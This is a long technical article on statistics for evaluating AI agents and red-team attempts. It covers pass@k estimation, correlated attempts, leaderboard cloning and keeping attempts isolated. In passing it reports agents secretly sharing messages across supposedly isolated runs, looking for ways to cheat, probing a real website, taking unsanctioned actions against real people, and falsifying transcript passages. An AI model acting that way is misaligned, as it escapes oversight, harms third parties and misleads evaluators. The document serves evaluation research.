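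*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) tests a charge of this kind on language models that search for stock-trading strategies. Each candidate tested subtracts a toll from the search's starting budget, each certified improvement adds a reward, and the search stops when the budget runs out. The toll had no measurable benefit. A simpler rule, which stopped the search once its best candidate had stayed at or below the acceptance threshold for several tests in a row, reached the same outcome as the full search after eight or nine candidates instead of about a hundred. Most of those hundred were variations on one another, and Gençay estimates that the full set amounted to only six to eight effectively independent candidates.

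### Credit for distinct findings only

Someone looking for security flaws usually wants to find different ones rather than get ten reports of the same one. If all successes at a task count as the same finding, the credit is the maximum of the attempts' scores instead of their sum. In the example, this lowers the expected credit for ten attempts from 1.0 to 0.39.

With several possible findings, each has its own chance of turning up. If a single attempt reports finding *j* with probability *q*ⱼ and the attempts are independent, then

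expected number of distinct findings = sum over findings of [1 − (1 − *q*ⱼ)^*k*].

Each term is a pass@*k* for one finding. If *q*ⱼ varies between groups of attempts, Jensen's inequality applies to each term, so correlation lowers the expected total. The expected total is the sum of these terms even if finding one flaw makes finding another more or less likely.

Suppose a program has one obvious flaw, which half of all attempts find, and nine obscure ones, each of which 1% of attempts find. On average, ten attempts produce 5.9 reports but only 1.9 distinct flaws, and a hundred attempts produce 59 reports and 6.7 distinct flaws. Under a sum rule, most of the score comes from the obvious flaw. A distinct-findings rule gives evaluators a reason to steer later attempts away from that flaw, but it also requires somebody to decide when two findings are the same, which can be difficult when attacks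 differ only in wording.

### Graded scores

Many scorers grade an attempt, for example by rating how harmful a reply is, instead of only passing or failing it. Suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that every pair of attempts has the same correlation, *r*. The score of attempt *i* can then be written as

*X*ᵢ = μ + σ[√*r* × *C* + √(1 − *r*) × *E*ᵢ],

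where *C* is the part that all attempts share and *E*ᵢ is each attempt's own part. Both are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Picking the best attempt means picking the largest *E*ᵢ, because *C* is the same for all of them and averages zero. The expected best score is therefore

μ + σ × √(1 − *r*) × *m*ₖ,

where *m*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* independent standard normal variables. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed more generally how to obtain the average and spread of the best, second-best and later scores at any equal correlation from the independent case. There is no simple exact formula for *m*ₖ, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a table of computed values. The gains below, in standard deviations above the mean, follow from it.

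| Attempts, *k* | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

At a correlation of 0.9, ten attempts raise the expected maximum less than two independent attempts do, and a hundred raise it less than three do, though it keeps rising slowly as *k* grows. For the mean, a hundred attempts at this correlation have an effective number of 1.1, which can't exceed 1.11 however many attempts are added.

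The formula should not be used for pass-or-fail results, which are far from normally distributed. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives an upper limit on the expected maximum for scores with any distribution. For *k* equally correlated scores, the limit on the gain works out to σ × √(1 − *r*) × (*k* − 1)/√*k*, which also contains the factor √(1 − *r*). The expected gain from ten attempts is therefore at most 2.85 standard deviations at *r* = 0 and 0.90 at *r* = 0.9.

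Assuming that all attempts are equally correlated is a simplification, because attempts often come in families. An evaluator might write five different attacks and make twenty small variations of each. If the variations within a family always get the same score and the families are independent, the gain from all hundred attempts is 1.16 standard deviations, the same as from five independent attempts. A hundred independent attempts would gain 2.51.

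*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) measures this redundancy by dividing *k*² by the sum of the squared entries in the table of correlations between all attempts. For the five families, this gives 100²/(5 × 20²) = 5. Similarly, *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) concludes that when researchers try many analyses and report the best result, what matters is how many statistically distinguishable analyses they search rather than how many they run.

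### Winner-take-most contests

Under winner-take-most scoring, the best entry receives nearly all the credit. A contest with one large prize works this way, as does a leaderboard if people look only at the top. Poor entries lower an entrant's result little or not at all, so the result is the score of the entrant's best entry. Adding entries, even nearly identical ones, can raise that score but cannot lower it.

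Whether it is worth submitting many near-identical entries to such a contest depends on how much effort each one takes. A hundred variants with a correlation of 0.9 raise the expected best score by 0.79 standard deviations. If a person has to write each variant, the same effort might be better spent on three independent ideas, which would raise it by 0.85. If a program can generate the variants with almost no effort, the entrant has little reason not to submit them all, and the gain may be enough to win a close contest.

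Copies have no such advantage under averaged scoring, because ten copies of an entry have the same expected mean score as one. If the contest pays for each successful attempt, ten exact copies have ten times the expected payment of a single entry, but also ten times the standard deviation, because they all succeed or fail together. In the example, the standard deviation of the payment is 3.0, compared with 0.95 for ten independent attempts with the same expected payment.

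An exact copy also adds nothing to a maximum if the scoring is repeatable. It can raise the maximum only when scores vary by chance, because of the agent's randomness, the scorer's inconsistency or the choice of opponents.

### Cloned entries on model leaderboards

On Arena, users compare the answers of two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The ranking is based on a limited number of votes, so chance can put two copies of the same model in different places. In an earlier experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies to Arena, and one ranked several places above the other, although the confidence intervals of their scores overlapped.

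Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, studied when a company could gain from submitting such clones. Each clone collects its own votes, which gives the company another chance to score high by luck. Adding a clone also slightly changes everyone's score, because it is another competitor, but this effect shrinks as the numbers of votes and models grow. They proved that with enough votes and models, an extra copy benefits the company whenever the model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard the company cares about.

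Their simplest case has *n* companies with equally good models. If one company submits *k* copies and the others submit one each, its chance of winning is *k*/(*k* + *n* − 1). With ten companies, that chance is 10% with one entry, 53% with ten and 92% with a hundred. If all ten companies submitted ten copies, each would again have a 10% chance, and the organizers would have to spread their votes over a hundred entries instead of ten.

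Hays and colleagues then simulated votes using Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest on specialized leaderboards such as coding, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models and many models with similar scores. The best and worst models gained almost nothing. The simulation shows how much cloning could raise a model's rank under Arena's ranking method, but not how often companies do it.

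### Rules against duplicates

The most direct response is to ban entries that are too similar, and CrunchDAO's *Duplicate Predictions* describes such a rule for forecasting contests. If two sets of predictions from the same user or team have a rank correlation above 95%, only the better one remains eligible for prizes. The rule also applies to chains of similar entries. If A resembles B, B resembles C, and C resembles D, only A remains eligible, even if A and D are not especially similar.

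The rule stops an entrant from winning several prizes with one idea. But the better entry of a pair always stays, so the entrant may still benefit from having several chances, at least if "better" refers to the score that decides the prize. Variants just below the threshold also remain eligible. If ten entries' scores had a correlation of 0.94, the best would still be expected to score 0.38 standard deviations higher than a single entry, though the correlation between predictions may differ from the correlation between scores.

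Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, a method that needs no test of similarity. Each company ranks its own models before the results are known, and a model's final score can't be higher than that of any model the company ranked above it. With two clones, the one the company ranked first keeps its own score, and the other gets the lower of the two scores. The company's best final score therefore comes from one draw instead of the better of two. In simulations, this removed nearly all of the gain from cloning, although a few models still rose by up to about two places.

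You-Rank-We-Rank depends on the company choosing its favorite in advance. If a leaderboard accepts new entries continuously, a company could submit one clone after another, watch the results and place each new clone at the top of its ranking until one gets lucky. A company that competes on several leaderboards may also have a reason to rank its models dishonestly, for example to keep a stronger closed model's poor score from hurting an open model.

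Another approach is to raise the threshold for success as attempts accumulate, but near-duplicates can undermine this too. Gençay studied a search that accepts a candidate only if its score is higher than luck alone would be expected to produce. This threshold is the standard deviation of all scores so far, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of scores. A near-duplicate with an average score raises the factor slightly but lowers the standard deviation by more. If a search with 50 candidates adds 50 more that all score exactly the average, the threshold falls by about 22%. Testing more mediocre candidates can therefore get the best candidate accepted.

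Gençay rejects exact duplicates before testing them and proposes two defenses against near-duplicates. One sets a minimum for the standard deviation before the search begins, which limits how far the threshold can fall. The other never lets the threshold fall, but it rejects some candidates that should pass. Even then, whoever runs a search that has already found an acceptable candidate has a mild incentive to fill the remaining attempts with near-duplicates, because more varied candidates could raise the threshold above that candidate's score.

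## Designing the attempts and keeping them separate

The evaluator's choices before the first run partly determine how similar the attempts are. The evaluator must keep some parts of the setup the same, can vary others, and must divide a limited budget between attempts. These choices don't help if information then passes between the attempts.

### What stays fixed

All attempts used to estimate one success probability need the same model version, harness, tools, safeguards, scorer and budget (the limit on tokens, time or money).

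The harness can matter more than anything else on that list. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured its effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where automated tests decide whether the agent's fix works. Three open models were each run in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and each of these twelve configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. At the same temperature, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one harness and 34.9% in the other. Pooling the two would give 49.2%, which is about 14 percentage points away from the result in either harness.

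A setup can also change by accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a misconfigured prompt in some of these runs led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Those runs tested something different from the rest. An evaluator who saves the exact prompt, model version and settings with every attempt can find such cases and analyze them separately.

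### What varies

The smallest change is a new random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. This is enough to make the text of two attempts differ almost at once. In the SWE-Bench experiment, two runs of DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1.0 typically first differed at token position 5, about 0.5% of the way through.

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, although the model then always picks the most likely token. For DeepSWE-preview, setting the temperature to 0 only moved the typical first difference between runs from token 5 to token 56. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way servers process several requests together can slightly change the model's calculations, and once one token differs, the model continues from a different text.

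In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 had to add a method to a piece of web software. Their reasoning matched for 93 tokens, then one run proposed to "search" for the relevant code and the other to "check" it. The "search" run looked in a single file, put the method in the wrong place and failed, while the "check" run searched a whole directory and succeeded.

Attempts with different text can still have the same result. When Devstral-2 worked in its better harness, five differently worded attempts at the same task all succeeded 49.1% of the time and all failed 23.8% of the time, so the outcomes matched in almost three-quarters of cases. Evaluators should not treat varied transcripts as evidence that results are independent.

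Temperature also affects how often an agent succeeds. In the same harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, but the scores of its ten runs varied just as much at both temperatures. Choosing temperature 0 to reduce variation would therefore have changed the quantity being measured without reducing the variation. For Devstral-2, temperature made no clear difference. The safest choice is the temperature that real users or attackers would use.

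Results also vary with the wording of the prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* cites several experiments in which changes that kept the prompt's meaning, such as different spacing, punctuation or order of examples, substantially shifted a model's performance. If all attempts use one wording, that wording may raise or lower all their results together. An evaluator can write several versions and make some attempts with each. The average result then estimates performance across possible wordings, and its precision depends more on the number of versions than on the number of attempts.

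Evaluators can go further by telling each attempt to follow a different strategy. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, and found that making an agent's ideas more varied improved its results. This supports assigning strategies when testing whether an agent can do something at all, since the evaluator wants to avoid a hundred attempts that repeat one bad plan. Strategies shouldn't be assigned when estimating how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, because ordinary users don't assign them. Since the attempts no longer share a setup, the report should list the strategies instead of presenting the score as a plain pass@*k*.

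### A few long attempts or many short ones

Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to test on one benchmark, ExploitBench. Because agent evaluations are expensive, evaluators who want to know whether any attempt succeeds must decide how long to let each attempt run.

Suppose a short attempt at a task succeeds 10% of the time. Two independent short attempts succeed at least once 19% of the time, so one attempt of twice the length is a better use of the budget only if it succeeds more than 19% of the time. Correlation between the short attempts lowers this threshold, which strengthens the case for longer attempts. In the earlier example, with an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.25, two short attempts succeed at least once only 16.8% of the time. For a single attempt ten times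 as long to be better than ten short ones, it has to succeed more than 39% of the time, compared with 65% if the short attempts were independent.

A pilot can show where the balance lies. The evaluator runs some long attempts and notes when each one succeeds, which also shows how many would have succeeded under any shorter limit. In an invented example, 40 attempts at one task run for up to eight hours. Four succeed within one hour, 12 within two, 16 within four and 18 within eight. If the attempts are independent, a budget of eight hours could buy any of the following:

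| Attempts | Success rate of each | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Eight of one hour | 10% | 57% |
| Four of two hours | 30% | 76% |
| Two of four hours | 40% | 64% |
| One of eight hours | 45% | 45% |

One-hour attempts often stop just before they would have succeeded, while most eight-hour attempts that haven't succeeded after two hours are stuck. The best time limit will differ from task to task. The method also assumes that agents would have worked the same way under a shorter limit, which may be false if the harness shows them how much time they have.

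The calculation is useful when an attacker could choose the length of each attempt. To estimate the success rate in ordinary use, evaluators should instead give each attempt the budget a user would give it.

Comparing the average success rates of two agents requires many runs. In the SWE-Bench experiment, the standard deviation between runs of the same configuration was typically 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 runs per agent for a difference of one point.

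### Parallel attempts, sequential attempts and teams

Parallel attempts each start fresh and receive no information from the others, even if they run at different times. For a claim about one task in a fixed setup, each attempt is an independent unit.

Sequential attempts carry something forward, such as notes, files or an attacker's memory of earlier refusals. Only the first has a fresh start, so the independent unit is the whole sequence. If *h*ᵢ is the chance that try *i* succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, then

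chance of at least one success in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₖ).

Suppose the first try has a 2% chance of success and the agent learns enough from each failure to add two percentage points, reaching 20% on the tenth try. At least one of the ten tries then succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 18% for ten independent tries at 2%. As failures accumulate, learning raises *h*ᵢ and differences in difficulty lower it, so if the success rate stays level from one try to the next, the two effects may be canceling out.

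An evaluator who runs ten sequences of up to ten tries has only ten independent observations, although the agent may have tried a hundred times. If seven sequences succeed, the estimated success rate per sequence is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%. To narrow that interval, the evaluator would need more sequences, each from a clean start, rather than more tries within each sequence.

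A team of agents that divide the work and exchange messages also counts as one attempt, however many members it has. An agent that hands parts of its task to copies of itself counts as one attempt too. To test whether teamwork helps, evaluators need to compare several separate teams with groups of isolated agents that receive the same total budget.

| Design | What passes between attempts | Independent unit |
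|---|---|---|
| Parallel attempts | Nothing | One attempt |
| Sequential attempts | Results, notes or files from earlier tries | The whole sequence |
| Team of agents | Messages, files and shared plans | The whole team |
| Parallel attempts with a leak | Whatever the agents managed to share | The connected group |

### When isolated agents share information

Agents that evaluators intend to run separately may end up working together. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluation organization, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents teamed up with exact duplicates working on the same task. One agent became a coordinator, and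 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with it.

A similar case followed in October, when the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task to see whether they would break rules. The research organization Epoch AI confirms in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that agents in these tests probed its site. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, agents also shared findings, and one completed its task with a technique that another had passed on. Its success is evidence of what the two agents could do together, but doesn't show that it could have succeeded alone.

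The effect on the scores depends on what the agents share. Suppose that 100 agents work on the same task and each has a 2% chance of finding the solution alone. If they are isolated, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@100) is 87%, the average success rate (pass@1) is 2%, and the chance that all succeed (pass^100) is practically zero. If the first agent to find the solution tells all the others in time, either everyone succeeds or nobody does. Pass@100 stays at 87%, but pass@1 and pass^100 also rise to 87%. The results would make the agent look highly capable and highly reliable, even though an agent working alone would fail 98% of the time.

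Sharing partial results can raise pass@*k* too. METR found that the agents reached milestones none of them could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the others. Their failures partly resulted from these experiments, so they don't measure individual ability either. Sharing could also lower the score if all the agents followed the same mistaken lead.

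When information has spread through a whole group, the cautious choice is to count the group as one joint attempt. If 1,200 independent attempts at a task all succeeded, an evaluator could be 95% confident that the success probability was above 99.7%. At the same confidence level, one joint success by a group of 1,200 gives a lower limit of only 5% for similar groups and no estimate for a lone agent.

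In 10 of AISI's 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. One agent had left material behind that later agents found and used, and AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviors, arising mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. That 21% rate would be a poor estimate of how often a Mythos 5 agent starting fresh acts this way, because some of the nine runs built on what an agent had done in an earlier one.

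Attempts that ended before the first exchange between agents remain separate, as do those that demonstrably had no contact. But excluding the connected agents can bias the result. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake. Excluding them would leave fewer impossible tasks in the sample and raise the success rate. The evaluator should therefore examine such tasks separately and report the result both with and without the affected attempts.

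### Signs of hidden dependence

A success rate that rises with run order suggests that later attempts are benefiting from earlier ones. Suppose that 6 of 60 attempts at a task succeed, and at least five of the successes fall among the last 15 attempts. If order made no difference, this would happen about 0.3% of the time. The calculation is valid only if the evaluator chose to look at the last 15 before seeing the results. A rise may also come from something like a model update or a repaired tool, which would mean that the setup changed between attempts.

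Another warning sign is when attempts that started hours apart all succeed within a few minutes, since a shared discovery could explain the timing. Clustered successes are less suspicious when the attempts started together and needed about the same amount of work, because they would naturally finish together.

Repeated wording and identical wrong answers are harder to interpret, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes without any contact. A shared detail is much stronger evidence of a common source if an agent was unlikely to produce it from the task alone, as with an arbitrary file name, an invented label or a long wrong number that appears in several transcripts.

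Scores can also vary more between complete runs of a benchmark than they would if attempts were independent. If something affects a whole run, such as a server fault or a leak, its tasks tend to succeed or fail together. The SWE-Bench results can be used to check for this. For a task with success probability *p*, one attempt has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*), and five independent attempts include both successes and failures with probability 5*v*(1 − *v*). For Devstral-2 in its better harness, 27.1% of groups of five were mixed in this way. Because *v* is never above 0.25, its average over tasks must lie between 0.271/5 and 0.271/3.75, or 0.054 and 0.072. Dividing by 500 tasks and taking the square root gives an expected standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points between runs. The observed figure was 1.1, so these runs show no sign of a shared disturbance. The check would not detect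 a leak that helped every run equally.

Most of these signs don't show up in scores alone. AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces a tool for following long transcripts, notes that a final score shows little about which approaches agents tried or how the test setup affected their work. AISI's earlier *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found faults in the agents' tools, which can make many attempts fail for the same reason. Automated reading of transcripts also has limits. METR had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable, and about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages that agents had falsified.

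### Keeping attempts apart

Before every attempt, a clean reset restores the same saved environment, including files, accounts, caches and any memory the harness keeps. Resetting only the agent's conversation is not enough if its files remain.

Each attempt also needs separate storage for anything it can write that another attempt could otherwise read. Before relying on this separation, evaluators can test it by placing a harmless random string in one attempt's environment and checking whether any other attempt can find it.

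The log should record when every attempt started and finished, which machine it used, and the exact version of its setup. Evaluators should keep the log where agents can't change it. Shuffling the order of tasks and configurations beforehand makes the log more useful. If all attempts with one model ran before all attempts with another, a leak or a gradual change in the setup could look like a difference between the models.

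The most direct way to test whether attempts influenced one another is to repeat a random sample of them in stricter isolation. Suppose that 60% of the original attempts at a task succeeded, but only 3 of 20 isolated ones do. If the true success rate were still 60%, three or fewer successes would occur less than once in 20,000 such samples. The isolated attempts then give the better estimate of a single agent's success rate, and the original ones may amount to one joint attempt.

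The sample should include failures as well as successes. Repeating only the successes will usually give a lower pass rate even if nothing leaked, because some of them were lucky. In ShellBench, where GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts with a correlation of 0.63, the expected pass rate for repeats of successful attempts is only about 86%.

Isolation must not remove anything else that the agents need. AISI had given its agents internet access to download tools, and without those tools they might fail for reasons unrelated to sharing. An evaluator who cuts off the network for the repeat should install the same tools in advance.

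## Computing success rates and their uncertainty

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, *c*/*n* estimates its probability of success on that task, *p*. Estimating pass@k takes more care, as does estimating how far a benchmark average could be from the true value.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The obvious method is to put *c*/*n* in place of *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If an agent succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts, this naive formula puts pass@5 at 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2%. Chen and colleagues instead count groups of attempts:

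1. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of different groups of *k* that can be picked from *n* attempts. Ten attempts contain C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five.
2. A group has no success only if all its members come from the *n* − *c* failures. Eight failures contain C(8, 5) = 56 groups of five.
3. The share of groups with at least one success is the estimate:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

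In the example, this is 1 − 56/252 = 77.8%. If fewer than *k* attempts failed, every group contains a success, so the estimate is 100%.

The counting formula is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the evaluation. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) contains a short proof. Any particular group of *k* independent attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the expected share of groups that fail entirely is also (1 − *p*)^*k*.

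The 77.8% estimate is preferable because the naive formula gives estimates that are too low on average. Its 67.2% is exactly right if *p* is 0.2, but the evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to use *c*/*n*, which varies by chance. When *c*/*n* is too low, the naive estimate falls by more than it rises when *c*/*n* is too high by the same amount. For example, if *p* is 0.2 and many evaluators make ten attempts each, their naive estimates of pass@5 average 59.4%, while their estimates from the counting formula average the correct 67.2%. The naive formula is equivalent to drawing five attempts from the log with replacement, so it can count the same failure twice.

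*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses the counting formula for attack success rates too, and its simulations show the same bias in the naive formula. The counting formula is unbiased even when *n* equals *k*, although Jiang and colleagues list a large *n* relative to *k* among its assumptions. A larger *n* only makes the estimate less noisy. When *k* is greater than *n*, the formula is undefined, and an evaluator needs a model of how success probabilities are distributed.

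For pass^k, the evaluator counts the groups made up only of successes, as Yao and colleagues do:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With 8 successes in 10 attempts, pass^5 is 56/252 = 22.2%. The naive formula gives 0.8⁵ = 32.8%, and here its bias is upward.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, uses the naive formula for pass^k because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than *k* successes, which makes models hard to tell apart on difficult tasks. But the naive formula greatly overestimates pass^k on those tasks. If *p* is 0.2, the true pass^5 is 0.03%, while the naive estimate from 20 attempts averages 0.13%, about four times as much. Milletarì and Kundu add that a smaller standard error doesn't make the naive estimate more accurate, because the standard error doesn't include the bias. Reporting pass^k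 for a smaller *k* is a better way to separate weak models.

### Which attempts the estimate describes

The counting formula works even if the attempts are not independent, as long as they are interchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probabilities. Every group of *k* attempts then has the same chance of failing entirely, so the expected share of groups that fail entirely equals that chance. The estimate is therefore unbiased for *k* attempts that are related in the same way as those in the log.

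An estimate of pass@k may be badly wrong for attempts that are related differently from the ones used to compute it. Suppose that an agent makes a plan at the start of each session and keeps it. The plan is sound 40% of the time, an attempt with a sound plan succeeds half the time, and an attempt with a bad plan always fails. A single attempt then succeeds 20% of the time. If many evaluators each run one session of ten attempts, their estimates of pass@5 will average 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 38.8%. This is correct for five attempts in one session, but an attacker who starts a new session for each of five attempts will succeed at least once 67.2% of the time.

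The error in pass^k goes in the opposite direction. All five attempts succeed 1.25% of the time when they share one session and 0.03% of the time when each has its own. *Bank-World* states that its pass^k figures describe fresh attempts only if the recorded attempts were independent and came from the same fixed setup.

To fix this, the evaluator needs many sessions rather than more attempts in the same session. The evaluator can then take one attempt from each session and apply the formula with *n* as the number of sessions. The same reasoning applies to attacks that share a strategy.

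When the *k* attempts come from *k* different agents, the formula is different. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, multiply the agents' failure rates on each task and subtract the product from 1. This is unbiased if the runs are independent, because each agent contributes only one attempt and no failure can count twice. They used it to compare a coding agent that had an ordinary command line with one that had a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it. Each agent made three runs on 500 software problems. Much of the apparent complementarity between the two agents was chance. In a single pair of runs, the debugger agent solved problems that the other missed, but with the model GPT-OSS-120B, two command-line runs solved 64.7% of problems at least once, compared with 60.0% for one run of each kind.

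### Uncertainty for a single task

The 252 groups of five in the example overlap heavily, so they are far from 252 separate observations. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the counting formula by working out how many attempts two random groups share. For pass@k on one task with independent attempts, it is

sum over *r* from 1 to *k* of [C(*k*, *r*) × C(*n* − *k*, *k* − *r*) / C(*n*, *k*)] × [(1 − *p*)^(2*k* − *r*) − (1 − *p*)^(2*k*)].

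The first bracket is the chance that two groups share exactly *r* attempts. With *n* = 10, *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.2, the variance is 0.083, so the standard error is 29 percentage points.

Averaging over many tasks reduces this uncertainty. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making between 2*k* and 4*k* attempts per task and reports a worst-case 95% margin of error of 1.4 or 2.0 points, depending on the setting, for a benchmark of 974 programming problems. That advice doesn't apply to a red-team exercise with five attack goals, where the standard error of the average would still be about 13 points if every goal resembled the example.

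To use the variance formula, an evaluator has to put *c*/*n* in place of the unknown *p*. If all attempts failed or all succeeded, the result is a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. The Wilson interval avoids this problem for a single success rate. With *q* = *c*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[*q* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

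Zero successes in ten independent attempts give an interval for the success rate *p* from 0 to 28%, and two successes give one from 6% to 51%. With two successes, pass@5 for the task, calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 97%.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested the Wilson interval in simulations based on agents that operate phone apps. With three attempts, the Wilson interval contained the true success rate about 95% of the time, while the textbook interval, *q* ± 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), contained it only 25% of the time. The textbook interval did badly partly because most success rates in the simulations were close to 0 or 1, where three attempts usually all succeed or all fail and the interval shrinks to a point.

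### The variance of a benchmark average

A benchmark average varies with which tasks are sampled and with the outcomes of repeated attempts at the same task. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources of variation by treating the *m* tasks as random draws from a larger population of tasks, with *n* independent attempts at each.

1. The result at each task depends on chance. If a task has success probability *p*, its observed success rate has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.
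2. The tasks differ. Even if the evaluator knew every *p* exactly, another draw of tasks would have a different average. For one task, this contributes Var(*p*), the variance of the success probability across tasks.
3. The two parts add, and averaging over *m* independently drawn tasks divides their sum by *m*:

variance of the average = [Var(*p*) + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] / *m*.

More attempts shrink only the second part, while more tasks shrink both. Using the average success rate, *s*, and the intraclass correlation, ρ, Var(*p*) equals ρ*s*(1 − *s*) and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) equals (1 − ρ)*s*(1 − *s*). The formula then becomes

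variance of the average = *s*(1 − *s*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*] / *m*.

Suppose that *s* is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5. Then *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.21, split equally into 0.105 between tasks and 0.105 within tasks. If 500 attempts are divided into ten at each of 50 tasks, the variance of the estimated success rate is (0.105 + 0.105/10)/50 = 0.00231, and the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. If they are divided into one at each of 500 tasks, the variance is 0.21/500 = 0.00042, and the standard error is 2.0 points.

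| Tasks × attempts | Standard error for tasks in general | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 10 | 4.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 × 5 | 3.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 250 × 2 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 500 × 1 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

The last column is for an evaluator who only wants to know about these particular tasks. The tasks are then not a random sample, so the column leaves out Var(*p*). Its value is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of attempts. In the last row, however, the evaluator couldn't calculate it from the data, because one attempt per task isn't enough to tell how much of the variation is chance.

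A common mistake is to pool all 500 attempts as if they were independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.21/500), or 2.0 points, for every design. Mustahsan and colleagues give this formula for repeated runs, but later also give the correct two-part variance. For 50 tasks with ten attempts each, 2.0 points is less than half the correct standard error for tasks in general, but more than the correct one for the fixed set. In Milletarì and Kundu's example of 20 simulated tasks with 20 attempts each, the correct standard error for tasks in general was 7.3 points and the pooled one was 2.5. Adding more attempts at the same 20 tasks kept shrinking the pooled figure.

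An evaluator doesn't have to estimate the two parts separately. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends averaging the attempts at each task, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by √*m*. The result includes both parts because both make the task averages vary. The same calculation works for pass@k and pass^k, with each task's estimate in place of its average.

Tasks may also be related, for example when several use the same app or text. Miller handles this by treating each set of related tasks as one group. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, attributes this factor of three to repeated sampling of the same item, but the increase came from different questions about the same passage. For *n* attempts at one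 task with correlation ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which is 2.3 for ten attempts at a correlation of 0.5.

### These tasks or tasks in general

The smaller standard error is appropriate if only the tested tasks matter, as with a list of specific attacks that a product must withstand. A claim that an agent is good at hacking or safe in a browser requires the larger one because it also covers untested tasks.

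A precise score on fixed tasks may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks, and D'Oro and colleagues provide an extreme example. They recorded successful runs by a frontier model and wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. Running the script a thousand more times on OSWorld would have made its score more precise without providing any more information about the model's ability.

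When comparing two agents on the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their scores on each task, then the standard error of the mean difference. By Miller's formula, if the two agents' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with an unpaired analysis, because tasks that are hard for both agents no longer add noise.

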